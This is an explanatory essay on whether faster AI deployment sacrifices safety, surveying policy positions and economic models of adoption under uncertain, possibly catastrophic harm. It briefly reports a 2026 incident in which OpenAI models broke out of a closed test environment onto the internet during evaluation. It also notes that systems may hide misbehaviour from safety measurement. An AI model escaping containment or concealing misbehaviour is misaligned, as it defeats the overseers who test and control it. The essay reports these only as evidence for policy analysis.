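# Speed and safety in AI deployment: whether they trade off, and whether safety should be negotiable

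## What it means to trade safety against speed

Deployment is when an AI system goes into use outside its developer's own tests. Before then, the developer can look for faults, such as helping people build weapons, attacking computers without being asked to, or giving doctors bad advice. This testing takes weeks or months, and in the meantime nobody outside the company benefits from the system. People in AI policy have therefore long disagreed about whether earlier release means accepting less safety and, if it does, whether anyone should accept it.

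The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down and President Donald Trump rejected the idea. A common reply to both men is that speed and safety need not be traded off. People use this reply to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Three claims under one slogan

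The empirical claim is that no trade-off exists. Bengio, a computer scientist, and Privitera, the head of an AI-risk institute, made this claim in Time magazine in autumn 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit. They rejected the idea of a "trilemma" in which a society must choose between AI progress, AI safety and democratic participation. They proposed four policies that they consider compatible: invest in beneficial uses of existing models, fund research on trustworthy AI, put oversight under democratic control, and monitor progress through chip tracking, licences for developers and outside testing.

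The package shows that some measures serve all three values, but not that every further gain in safety can be had without sacrificing the others. Bengio and Privitera concede this. They write that putting safety above everything else has bad consequences of its own (keeping dangerous models closed, for instance, concentrates power in a few companies), and that the world might at some point have to slow or pause certain kinds of development. If safety does require a pause, safety and speed will conflict at that point. A fair reading of their argument is that there is a lot of room to improve both before that happens.

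The normative claim is that the trade-off exists and that people should not give up safety for speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, holds a moderate version. He accepts that delay can do harm, since he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and he favors coordination so that careful companies do not lose ground to rivals. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. He also writes there that the central trade-offs have become more acute, and that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account,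 but it suggests that caution does require sacrifices.

People in medicine often make the practical argument that patients and staff adopt only what they trust, so deployment can stay fast only if it is safe. In September 2026 a national commission on regulating medical AI, which the UK medicines regulator (the MHRA) had set up, published its report. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a comment from a University of Cambridge programme on AI, calls the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it a "false dichotomy". On this account, innovation more often depends on regulation, because much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI. Patients and staff come to trust AI through experience of systems that improve care, with safeguards they understand and someone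 to hold to account when things go wrong, rather than through publicity campaigns. The comment also uses "safe" in a broader sense, in which a hospital has to ask both whether the model passed its tests and whether particular people are using the system safely for a particular purpose.

Other sources describe the same mechanism. BMJ Group's *Regulating AI in healthcare* says the debate has moved from whether to use AI in medicine to the conditions under which staff and patients can trust it, and the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) cites a Health Foundation finding that the public ranks safety above speed. Outside medicine, Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before their makers can fix them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to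 be the test subjects. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" for this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

The mechanism is plausible, but it covers only harm that adopters can see and avoid by declining the product. A hospital can decline to buy a diagnostic tool it distrusts, but a firm attacked by somebody else's AI agents has no such choice. People also sometimes trust unsafe products and shun safe ones, so a developer may gain more speed by looking careful than by being careful. ai@cam gives no cases or figures to show how often safety increases speed.

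People on the other side argue that caution sacrifices too much, though they differ on what is lost. US Vice President Vance made the economic case at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Trump's concern is national advantage over China. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote his reason, "whoever wins AI wins", and report his view that winning would itself help with the risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent many such deaths, so people could also die because of delay.

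These opponents disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump told reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has dismissed the risks as overblown. Somebody who believes that isn't really trading safety for speed, because he sees little safety to lose. Bostrom grants that the danger may be very large and argues that, for people alive today, it is often worth accepting anyway. Better evidence about the danger could settle the argument with Huang but not the one with Bostrom, which is partly about how to weigh harms and benefits. The industry insiders who spoke to Mills (2026) for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* say that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety, whatever anyone would prefer.

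### The trade-off curve

Economists draw trade-offs like this as a curve. Here the curve is *S(d)*, the most safety that anyone could reach with a delay of length *d*. It rises because more time allows more testing, and it usually flattens because the early weeks of testing catch the easiest faults. A developer that delays by *d* and reaches *S(d)* is on the curve. One that reaches less is below it, and could get more safety with the same delay, the same safety with less delay, or some of both.

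Suppose a developer tests a model for eight weeks after training ends, then releases it. Five of those weeks go to tests that could have run during training, on intermediate versions of the model. Running them then would cut the delay to three weeks with no loss of testing. The remaining tests need the finished model, so the developer could eliminate the last three weeks only by testing less.

Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Let the model have 100 serious faults, and let five weeks of testing run alongside training.

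| Weeks of testing | Weeks of delay after training | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 80 |
| 6 | 1 | 88 |
| 7 | 2 | 92 |
| 8 | 3 | 94 |
| 9 | 4 | 95 |

The badly organised developer finds 94 faults and releases after eight weeks. By rearranging its schedule, it could test for nine weeks, find 95 faults, and release four weeks earlier. The empirical claim that speed and safety don't trade off is therefore true for this company only until it rearranges its schedule. After that, cutting the delay from three weeks to two leaves two more faults in the product, and cutting it from one week to none leaves eight more.

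Testing an unfinished model saves time only if the results are informative about the finished one. If some abilities appear late in training, the developer has to rerun the early tests, which adds back part of the five weeks.

The curve can also move. Better testing methods raise it, and Bengio and Privitera's call for more research on trustworthy AI is best read as a proposal to do that. It may fall as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives reasons why safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities: it is harder to measure, systems may try to hide misbehaviour, and human institutions do not speed up because models do. In the example, if automation shortened training to four weeks, only four weeks of tests could run during it, and the delay for the same eight weeks of testing would rise from three weeks to four.

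Much therefore depends on how much of today's danger comes from slack. Amodei writes in the second essay that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices: what safeguards they build, how carefully they train, how well they can see inside a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on his blog thezvi in December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as a belief that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution will be enough. He agrees that sloppy work makes things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of present systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is racing to build, and finds no argument in the essay that it is enough. In terms of the curve, he places the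 best developers much nearer to it than Amodei's optimism suggests, and thinks the whole curve lies too low at the delays now on offer. Neither man offers a measurement. Amodei's list also mixes better practice with delay, since holding a model back takes time however well a company is organised.

### Three ways to value safety

The curve shows which combinations of safety and speed are possible. The choice among them depends on how one values safety, which can be done in three quite different ways.

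One can weigh safety as one good among others. Alastair Denniston, who chairs the UK commission on medical AI, is close to this view. In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, he observes that in normal life people do not try to live in "absolute safety". When an interviewer for Digital Health's *Alastair Denniston* asked whether regulators should admit that absolute safety is impossible and give more value to speed, he said yes, though without going to the other extreme of thinking all change is good. In the table, suppose a week of delay is as bad as five undetected faults. The sixth week of testing is then worth the delay because it finds eight more faults, but the seventh is not because it finds only four, so the developer releases after the sixth week.

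One can instead set a safety threshold that a developer must show it has met before release. Above that threshold, speed and other benefits count again. Approval of new medicines works roughly like this, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes the same for AI models. If the threshold is 90 faults found, the developer tests for seven weeks. Greater harm from delay would not change the testing time, though it would if the developer were weighing safety against speed.

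The third way is lexical priority, a ranking in which no gain in speed can justify any loss of safety. A developer who follows it keeps testing for as long as another week might reveal another fault, possibly indefinitely. Amodei says that nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero, and if he is right, a strict lexical ranking forbids almost any release. Few people seem to hold so strict a view. Bostrom discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, but they also regard catastrophe as almost certain, so weighing the risks against the benefits could lead them to the same ban. A case with a tiny risk and a large benefit would distinguish the two approaches, because only someone who ranks safety lexically would still refuse.

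"Non-negotiable" can describe a threshold or a lexical ranking, and people also use it loosely for a good that matters a great deal. These three meanings imply very different rules for release.

### Why "transformative" matters

A new spreadsheet program doesn't need this analysis, because its maker can release it early and patch it. Three features of a transformative technology, one that could change most of an economy or society, alter the calculation.

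The obvious difference between ordinary research and development and work on artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most intellectual work) is the scale of the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety testing in the ordinary case as a friction whose main downside is delay. For artificial general intelligence, testing helps determine whether the result is a large gain or systemic ruin. Developers often call the burden of safety work an "alignment tax", a phrase that suits ordinary development better than artificial general intelligence.

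Irreversibility also matters, because a developer can repair a fault after release only if the damage done by then still allows it. Restraint now has what economists call option value. As *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) explains, it preserves the option to halt later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

Finally, much of the harm would be an externality, falling on people who never chose the risk. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A LessWrong reader, commenting on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, objects that his analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and gives the decision to a social planner. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are a partial answer, because death is also irreversible and the people who would die during a delay did not choose it. Irreversibility and lack of consent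 therefore count against both haste and delay, but they count more heavily against haste if the possible harm includes the end of everyone's prospects, which no ordinary delay threatens.

### Slowing development and slowing deployment

A government or company can slow the deployment of AI systems without slowing development, the work of building them. Observer recommends continuing to invest in chips, data centres and research while holding new models back from general release until they have been independently evaluated, much as drug companies keep inventing compounds that pharmacies cannot yet sell. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also supports separating the two, arguing that capability, deployment and social change may run on different timelines, so people with access to the newest systems must carry out security evaluations before deployment.

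Bostrom also separates developing a capability from deploying it. For many settings of his model, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". According to Mindplex's summary, *Bostrom on AI development*, safety research probably advances fastest just after the capability exists, when researchers can study the real system. The returns then diminish, so the useful pause lasts perhaps weeks to months.

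Amodei's first essay calls for slower improvement of the models themselves, and his second lists speed limits on recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) separately from testing and auditing. Observer, by contrast, treats "pacing" as control over release.

Which of them is right depends on whether the harm begins before deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between deployments of consequential changes, τ_AI, with the time needed to assess and respond to them, τ_response. A mismatch occurs when τ_AI is shorter, but it is not necessarily dangerous, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can delay deployment until further controls are ready. Such a delay protects only against harm that begins with deployment. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* recounts a 2026 incident in which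 OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet while researchers were still evaluating them, so three more weeks between training and release would not have prevented it.

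## Economic models of how fast to deploy when harms are uncertain

Economists who model this choice disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to deploy slowly or quickly. They can disagree even when they agree about the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a technology is safe (probability 0.9), it yields benefits of 10 a year for two years. If it is harmful (probability 0.1), it yields no benefits and causes a single irreversible loss, *L*.

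Full deployment now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1*L*, or 18 − 0.1*L*. If society instead waits a year, learns from that year's research whether the technology is safe, and deploys only if it is, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting gives up 9 in expected benefits and avoids an expected loss of 0.1*L*, so it is better when *L* exceeds 90. This gain is the option value of restraint, and it disappears if society would deploy regardless of what the research found.

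Research may not reveal whether the technology is safe, though, because some harms appear only in use. In that case, society could run a pilot at one-tenth scale, with an expected benefit of 0.9 and an expected harm of 0.01*L* in the first year. If the pilot shows that the technology is safe, society expands to full scale in the second year. This option adds an expected 9, for a total of 9.9 − 0.01*L*.

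If each way of learning works, then at *L* = 120 full deployment is worth 6, waiting 9 and the pilot 8.7. The table keeps *L* at 120 and changes only what reveals the truth in the first year.

| What reveals the truth | Deploy fully now | Wait a year | Pilot at one-tenth scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research alone | 6 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Any use, but not research | 6 | 0 | 8.7 |
| Only full-scale use | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |

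Waiting is worth 0 in the lower rows because society learns nothing during the year. Deploying after that year would be worth 9 − 12 = −3, so society would do better not to deploy. The 0.6 is the value of keeping an uninformative pilot at one-tenth scale for both years. Each option is best in one row, although the probability and size of the harm are the same in every row.

A pilot also has to be fairly reliable. If it fails to detect that a technology is harmful, society expands deployment and suffers the remaining nine-tenths of the loss. At *L* = 120, the pilot is better than full deployment only if it detects the harm more than three times in four.

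### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If so, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become. Some of those sectors can't switch back, so their damage continues.

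Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the model, society learns this only by waiting, because a coming disaster would become apparent at the same rate however many sectors had adopted the technology. With the paper's illustrative values, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent and falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without one, even if nobody has used the technology.

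The rule for each sector compares this year's gain with the expected cost of getting stuck. Let *O* and *N* be yearly output with the old and new technologies, *g* and *G* their growth rates, and *ρ* the rate at which society discounts the future. Let *μ* be the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* its yearly rate of arrival if so, *η* the chance that a sector can't switch back, and *δ* the damage as a multiple of new output. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt when

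*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [ *O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*) ].

The term in brackets is a stuck sector's permanent loss, which consists of the old technology's output and any damage beyond what the new technology produces. At the start of the illustration, *μλη* is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent a year. Even a sector with the smallest damage (*δ* = 1) should hold off until the new technology is 25 percent better than the old. As *μ* falls and the new technology improves relative to the old, adoption becomes optimal in sectors with larger damages. Optimal adoption is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

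Surprisingly, when damages are large, a technology that improves faster should, after an early period, spread more slowly. In an example where the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Their formula implies that at year 40 the slower-growing technology should be in over three-quarters of sectors and the faster-growing one in about 30 percent.

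One reason is that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth would make a disaster worse. The other is that delay sacrifices a smaller share of the value of future output when growth is faster. One year's output is 1.4 percent of the discounted value of all future output if growth is 2.6 percent, but only 0.2 percent if growth is 3.8 percent.

This result depends heavily on damage growing in step with productivity. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the paper, the economists rerun the model with damages fixed at their starting level. Adoption becomes much faster, and a technology that grows more quickly should now spread more quickly. The same reversal occurs among sectors whose damages are small compared with their output. The economists defend proportional damage by arguing that better language models would, for instance, write better disinformation. That seems right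 for deliberate misuse but is less obvious for accidents, which might become rarer as systems become more competent.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because others bear part of the damage. In one illustration, the firm bears only the square root of the damage, or 2 when the damage is 4. By year 30, firms would have adopted the slower-growing technology in about 92 percent of sectors, compared with an optimal 29 percent. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could be among the first to adopt because it profits from disinformation that harms everyone else. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without correcting the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

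### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, also allows for harm but changes how society learns about it. His model has two periods, and in the first a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this before the second period equals that share, rising from zero with no adoption to one with universal adoption.

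Start with harm that stops when people stop using the system. Say that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that results in the second period count for 90 percent as much as results in the first. A planner who can learn nothing should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 1/4. A planner who learns by doing should adopt everywhere at once as long as it is below about 39 percent. At 35 percent, universal adoption loses 0.4 in expectation in the first period. But there is a 65 percent chance that AI proves safe, which makes the second period worth 0.585, so the early loss is a price worth paying for the information. (In symbols the threshold is (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), for benefit *b*, damage *d* and discount factor *δ*. The January 2024 version prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the inequality in its proof gives a plus.)

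Irreversibility weakens this argument but does not eliminate it. Suppose that anything adopted in the first period must stay in use in the second. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20 percent would adopt everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but given the chance to learn should start with about 69 percent of the economy and hold back the rest in case of bad news. A planner who puts the probability at 26 percent would adopt nothing if there were nothing to learn, but should start with about 47 percent given the chance to learn.

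In Gans's model, the chance to learn changes first-period adoption. An optimist is a planner who would adopt if there were nothing to learn, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Optimist slower; pessimist faster, or no change |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Optimist slower; pessimist no change |

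Reversibility can also change the ranking in the two-year example. If half of the loss of 120 falls in each year and withdrawing the technology prevents the second half, full deployment is worth 18 − 6 = 12, compared with 9 for waiting.

The 47 percent start depends on a strong assumption about learning, that one percent adoption has only a one percent chance of exposing a harm. This makes small pilots nearly useless in the model. The assumption is far too pessimistic for many faults, since a hospital trial of a few thousand patients can find a side effect that would harm millions. It may be about right for harms that arise from mass use, such as the effect on schools when every pupil has a chatbot.

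### Which harms can appear without wide use

These papers disagree mostly because they assume different sources of learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from the journal that published Gans's article, states his objection to a moratorium: "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". If nothing can be learned during the pause, only someone very worried should want one. Acemoglu and Lensman would probably accept much of this. They describe learning that doesn't depend on use as a simplification, though a reasonable one because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They list learning through early adoption as a subject for future work.

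It therefore makes sense to ask the question separately for each harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works when the process being tested works the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI may make students easier to demoralise and cheating harder to detect, but in the long run it may also give students a personal tutor, and a short trial would not measure the net effect. His main examples are job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he associates fears of catastrophe with future systems rather than present ones.

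That choice of examples matters because learning by doing is useful only if society survives the harm and can act on what it learns. In the two-year example, full deployment also reveals the truth, but only after the whole loss has happened. For sudden and permanent harms, Gans's argument supports a small trial at most. Developers can also find some of these harms by testing before release.

How reversible a deployment is depends partly on preparation. Gans recommends funding research into several kinds of AI, because a regulator who discovers a harm in the dominant design can't do much if no alternative exists. He also finds that when adoption is reversible and people can learn about harms only through use, better defences against misinformation or cyberattacks reduce the damage from a harmful rollout, but also reduce the value of discovering the harm early.

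The timing of a pause for safety research matters, because researchers may learn more from a stronger model than from a weaker one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an extra period of safety research early in development with an equally long one later. If research is equally productive throughout and its findings apply fully to later models, the early period is better because it protects more of the development that follows. The later period can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have become outdated. Even then it may be worse, because developers go longer without the protection that research provides, and the model they have during the pause is more dangerous.

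### Pilots, and who should run them

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) treats small trials as much more likely to work. In its model, a developer can beta-test a system by releasing it to a limited group of users, and the first few users add more to the chance of learning something than later ones do. Some testing is therefore always better than none when deployment is reversible and the expected harm is too large for immediate full release. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example.

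Developers in this model still skip some tests that society would want and run others on too many people. They bear little of the harm to other people, and the economists assume that they are also more optimistic than the rest of society.

Taxing harm after it occurs would fix this only if developers and society agreed about the risks, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to owe much. Taxing expected harm in advance requires the regulator to know the beliefs of developers, who have a reason to feign pessimism to lower their tax. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose approval in two steps, similar to the staged authorisation the UK has considered for medical AI. The regulator first chooses between full release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to permit wider release or withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer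 believes, but its own beliefs must be sound.

Firms that buy AI also have to choose when to deploy it. Economists call a firm's right to postpone an investment a real option, and it is worth most when the future is uncertain and the money can't be recovered. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, applies this idea to a company choosing between deploying today's AI, running a pilot and waiting for better models. The danger here is obsolescence, because a company that builds its systems around today's model may get only part of the next one's improvement.

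In a simple example, a firm can spend 18 to install today's AI, which earns 10 a year. Next year's AI will be worth either 10 or 30 a year, with equal probability. If today's installation captures only a fifth of any improvement, it will earn an expected 12 next year, so deploying now is worth 10 − 18 + 12 = 4 over the two years. Waiting and installing only if the better model arrives is worth half of 30 − 18, or 6. Running a pilot before making that decision, at a cost of 1, makes the firm 20 percent better at using AI and is worth half of 36 − 18, minus the 1, or 8. If next year's AI is worth 4 more in either case, the value of the pilot rises by 2.4 and the value of waiting by 2, but the value of deploying today rises by only 0.8.

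So rapid progress can again be a reason to wait, although Tewari's firm waits only to protect its own money. The effect disappears if the firm can swap models cheaply. In this example, deploying immediately is best if the installation captures more than 60 percent of future improvement. There is some evidence that firms do wait. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues interpreted the cuts as waiting. This kind of caution slows deployment but doesn't necessarily make it safer, because the firm has no reason to count harm to outsiders and would install an AI system that was dangerous to others if it were profitable and easy to replace.

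### Speed limits that adapt

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* models a firm that raises the scale of a technology over time and can never lower it. As with real technologies, information comes both from scaling up and from spending time at a given scale. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years. The paper also accounts for regulators, who often know less than the firms they regulate.

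The firm bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. Suppose that one more step would bring society a gain of 10 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 50 with probability 0.2. The expected result for society is 8 − 10 = −2. A firm that keeps the whole gain and bears a fifth of the loss expects 8 − 2 = 6, so it takes the step. The regulator doesn't know how far the firm's interests differ from society's or what the firm has privately learned about the danger.

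An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the technology may scale by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The firm may scale freely up to the cap without paying anything, but may not exceed it. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast she would scale the technology if she ran it herself with only her own information. In the two-year example with *L* at 120, if any use reveals the truth and research does not, she would cap the first year at one-tenth of full scale. She would then raise the cap to full scale if the pilot went well and leave it unchanged if it went badly.

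Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule offers a better worst-case guarantee than this cap. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and she can do no better than the path she would have chosen herself. If the firm does know more, it may decide to stay below the cap. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so any news bad enough to make it hold back gives society even more reason to want it to. The firm's private knowledge can therefore improve on the regulator's path but can't make the outcome worse. The argument would fail for a firm more cautious than society, such as one that feared lawsuits over a useful product.

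Other rules can match this guarantee, for example by rewarding the firm for moving up to the limit, but a regulator wouldn't want to keep them. Once the firm had started to scale, she would do better to drop the reward so that the firm was free to stop early if it got bad news. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator would still want to enforce it at every later point, whatever the firm had done. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. Time consistency matters in practice because a firm that expects the rule to change can push ahead or hold back to influence the next one.

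The result extends earlier work by the same economists. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) found that adaptive quotas give the best guarantee when the regulator is learning too but can't tell what else the private sector has learned. The newer paper adds learning by waiting. It also shows that the result still holds when slower deployment has a second benefit, giving people time to make the technology safer through research or new laws.

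A rule that protects against the worst case doesn't necessarily give the highest expected payoff, and a regulator with good information about a particular firm might do better with a tailored rule. The proof also doesn't determine how high the cap should be. If the regulator believes that the harms are small, an adaptive speed limit can be so high that no firm ever reaches it. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature, since people learned a great deal from further scaling and it didn't cause significant harm. They leave the choice of limits to democratic deliberation.

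### The size of the loss

None of these economists estimates *L* for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume damages of between one and five times a sector's output. They set the probability of disaster at 20 percent, double the roughly 10 percent median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They say there is huge uncertainty about the relevant values. Gans assumes only that damage, if it occurs, exceeds the benefit. He observes that the benefits of AI are better documented than its harms, because researchers have already measured productivity gains. Harms that nobody has yet measured could still be larger than the benefits.

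In both of these models, people learn whether the harm is coming, while its size is fixed from the start. A decade without a disaster should make society think one less likely, but it would provide very little evidence about how bad a disaster would be.

The conclusions are sensitive to both numbers. If the probability of harm in the two-year example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, waiting would win only once *L* exceeded 990. The most likely value of *L* can also be a poor guide. Suppose that *L* is 50 with probability 0.9 and 1,000 with probability 0.1. At 50, full deployment is worth 13 and easily beats waiting. But the average loss is 145, which reduces the value of full deployment to 3.5 and makes waiting better. Two people could therefore agree about the probability of harm and its most likely size, but disagree about deployment because only one of them accounts for the rare, very large loss.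 Similarly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even if expected damages are small.

They also assume that one unit of damage cancels one unit of output, but acknowledge that this may not hold when the possible loss is human extinction, which other economists have modelled separately.

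## Economic models of how much catastrophic risk faster progress is worth

People often accept small risks of death in exchange for other things, such as higher pay for a dangerous job. If each of 10,000 workers will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for an extra $1,000, the group accepts one expected death for $10 million. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

The best argument that safety is negotiable even when everybody might die is that, for each person alive, extinction is one more way of dying, and delay also causes deaths. On this view, a small enough risk of extinction is worth taking for a large enough benefit. For advanced AI, published estimates of the largest risk worth taking range from almost zero to 97 percent.

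### How much risk a richer world is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. Average US consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. That ratio is enough for a simple illustration of how much extinction risk a person should accept for a permanent tenfold rise in consumption.

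Let today's consumption be 1, let *u*(*c*) be the value of a year lived at consumption *c*, and let death have a value of 0. A gamble with extinction probability *p* is worth taking if

(1 − *p*) × *u*(10) > *u*(1).

The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The largest acceptable risk is then ln 10 / (6 + ln 10), or about 28 percent.

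Economists more often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. If relative risk aversion is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. A tenfold rise in consumption increases the value of a year of life only from 6 to 6.9, so the largest acceptable risk is 0.9/6.9, or about 13 percent. A year is never worth more than 7, however rich people become, so no gain in consumption justifies a risk above one-seventh.

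| Permanent rise in consumption | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 8% |

Poorer people should accept more risk, because they have more to gain and less to lose. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 29 percent risk in exchange for unlimited consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 7 percent.

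This calculation is weakest in extrapolating from small risks to large ones. Workers' choices about tiny risks show roughly what a year of life is worth to them today, but they provide little evidence about a one in four chance of death. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the utility function, and the table shows how much it changes with that assumption.

### Adding growth and longer lives

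Jones asks when a society should stop using a dangerous technology. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. At today's consumption, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should continue. But a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption as people get richer, and society should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

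With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction reaches about one in three. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 percent in the first year, so society should never start under either utility function. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

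His second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Consumption also grows at 2 percent a year if society refuses AI, which makes refusal more attractive. With risk aversion of 2, the highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption falls from one in seven to one in fourteen.

The results change a lot if AI also lengthens life. The table shows the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking in this model if the yearly death rate stays at 1 percent, and if AI halves it to 0.5 percent.

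| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does. If somebody has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, discounts the future by another 1 percent a year, and values each year of life at 1, the rest of their life is worth 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. This person should therefore accept up to a 25 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for the longer life, even with no increase in consumption. Most of the 27 to 30 percent in the table comes from this effect.

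Discounting the future less has opposite effects on the acceptable risk depending on whether AI lengthens life. In one of Jones's examples, with unlimited consumption and risk aversion of 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent is partly due to population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixes the number of births each year and doubles the length of life, the acceptable risk is 50 percent.

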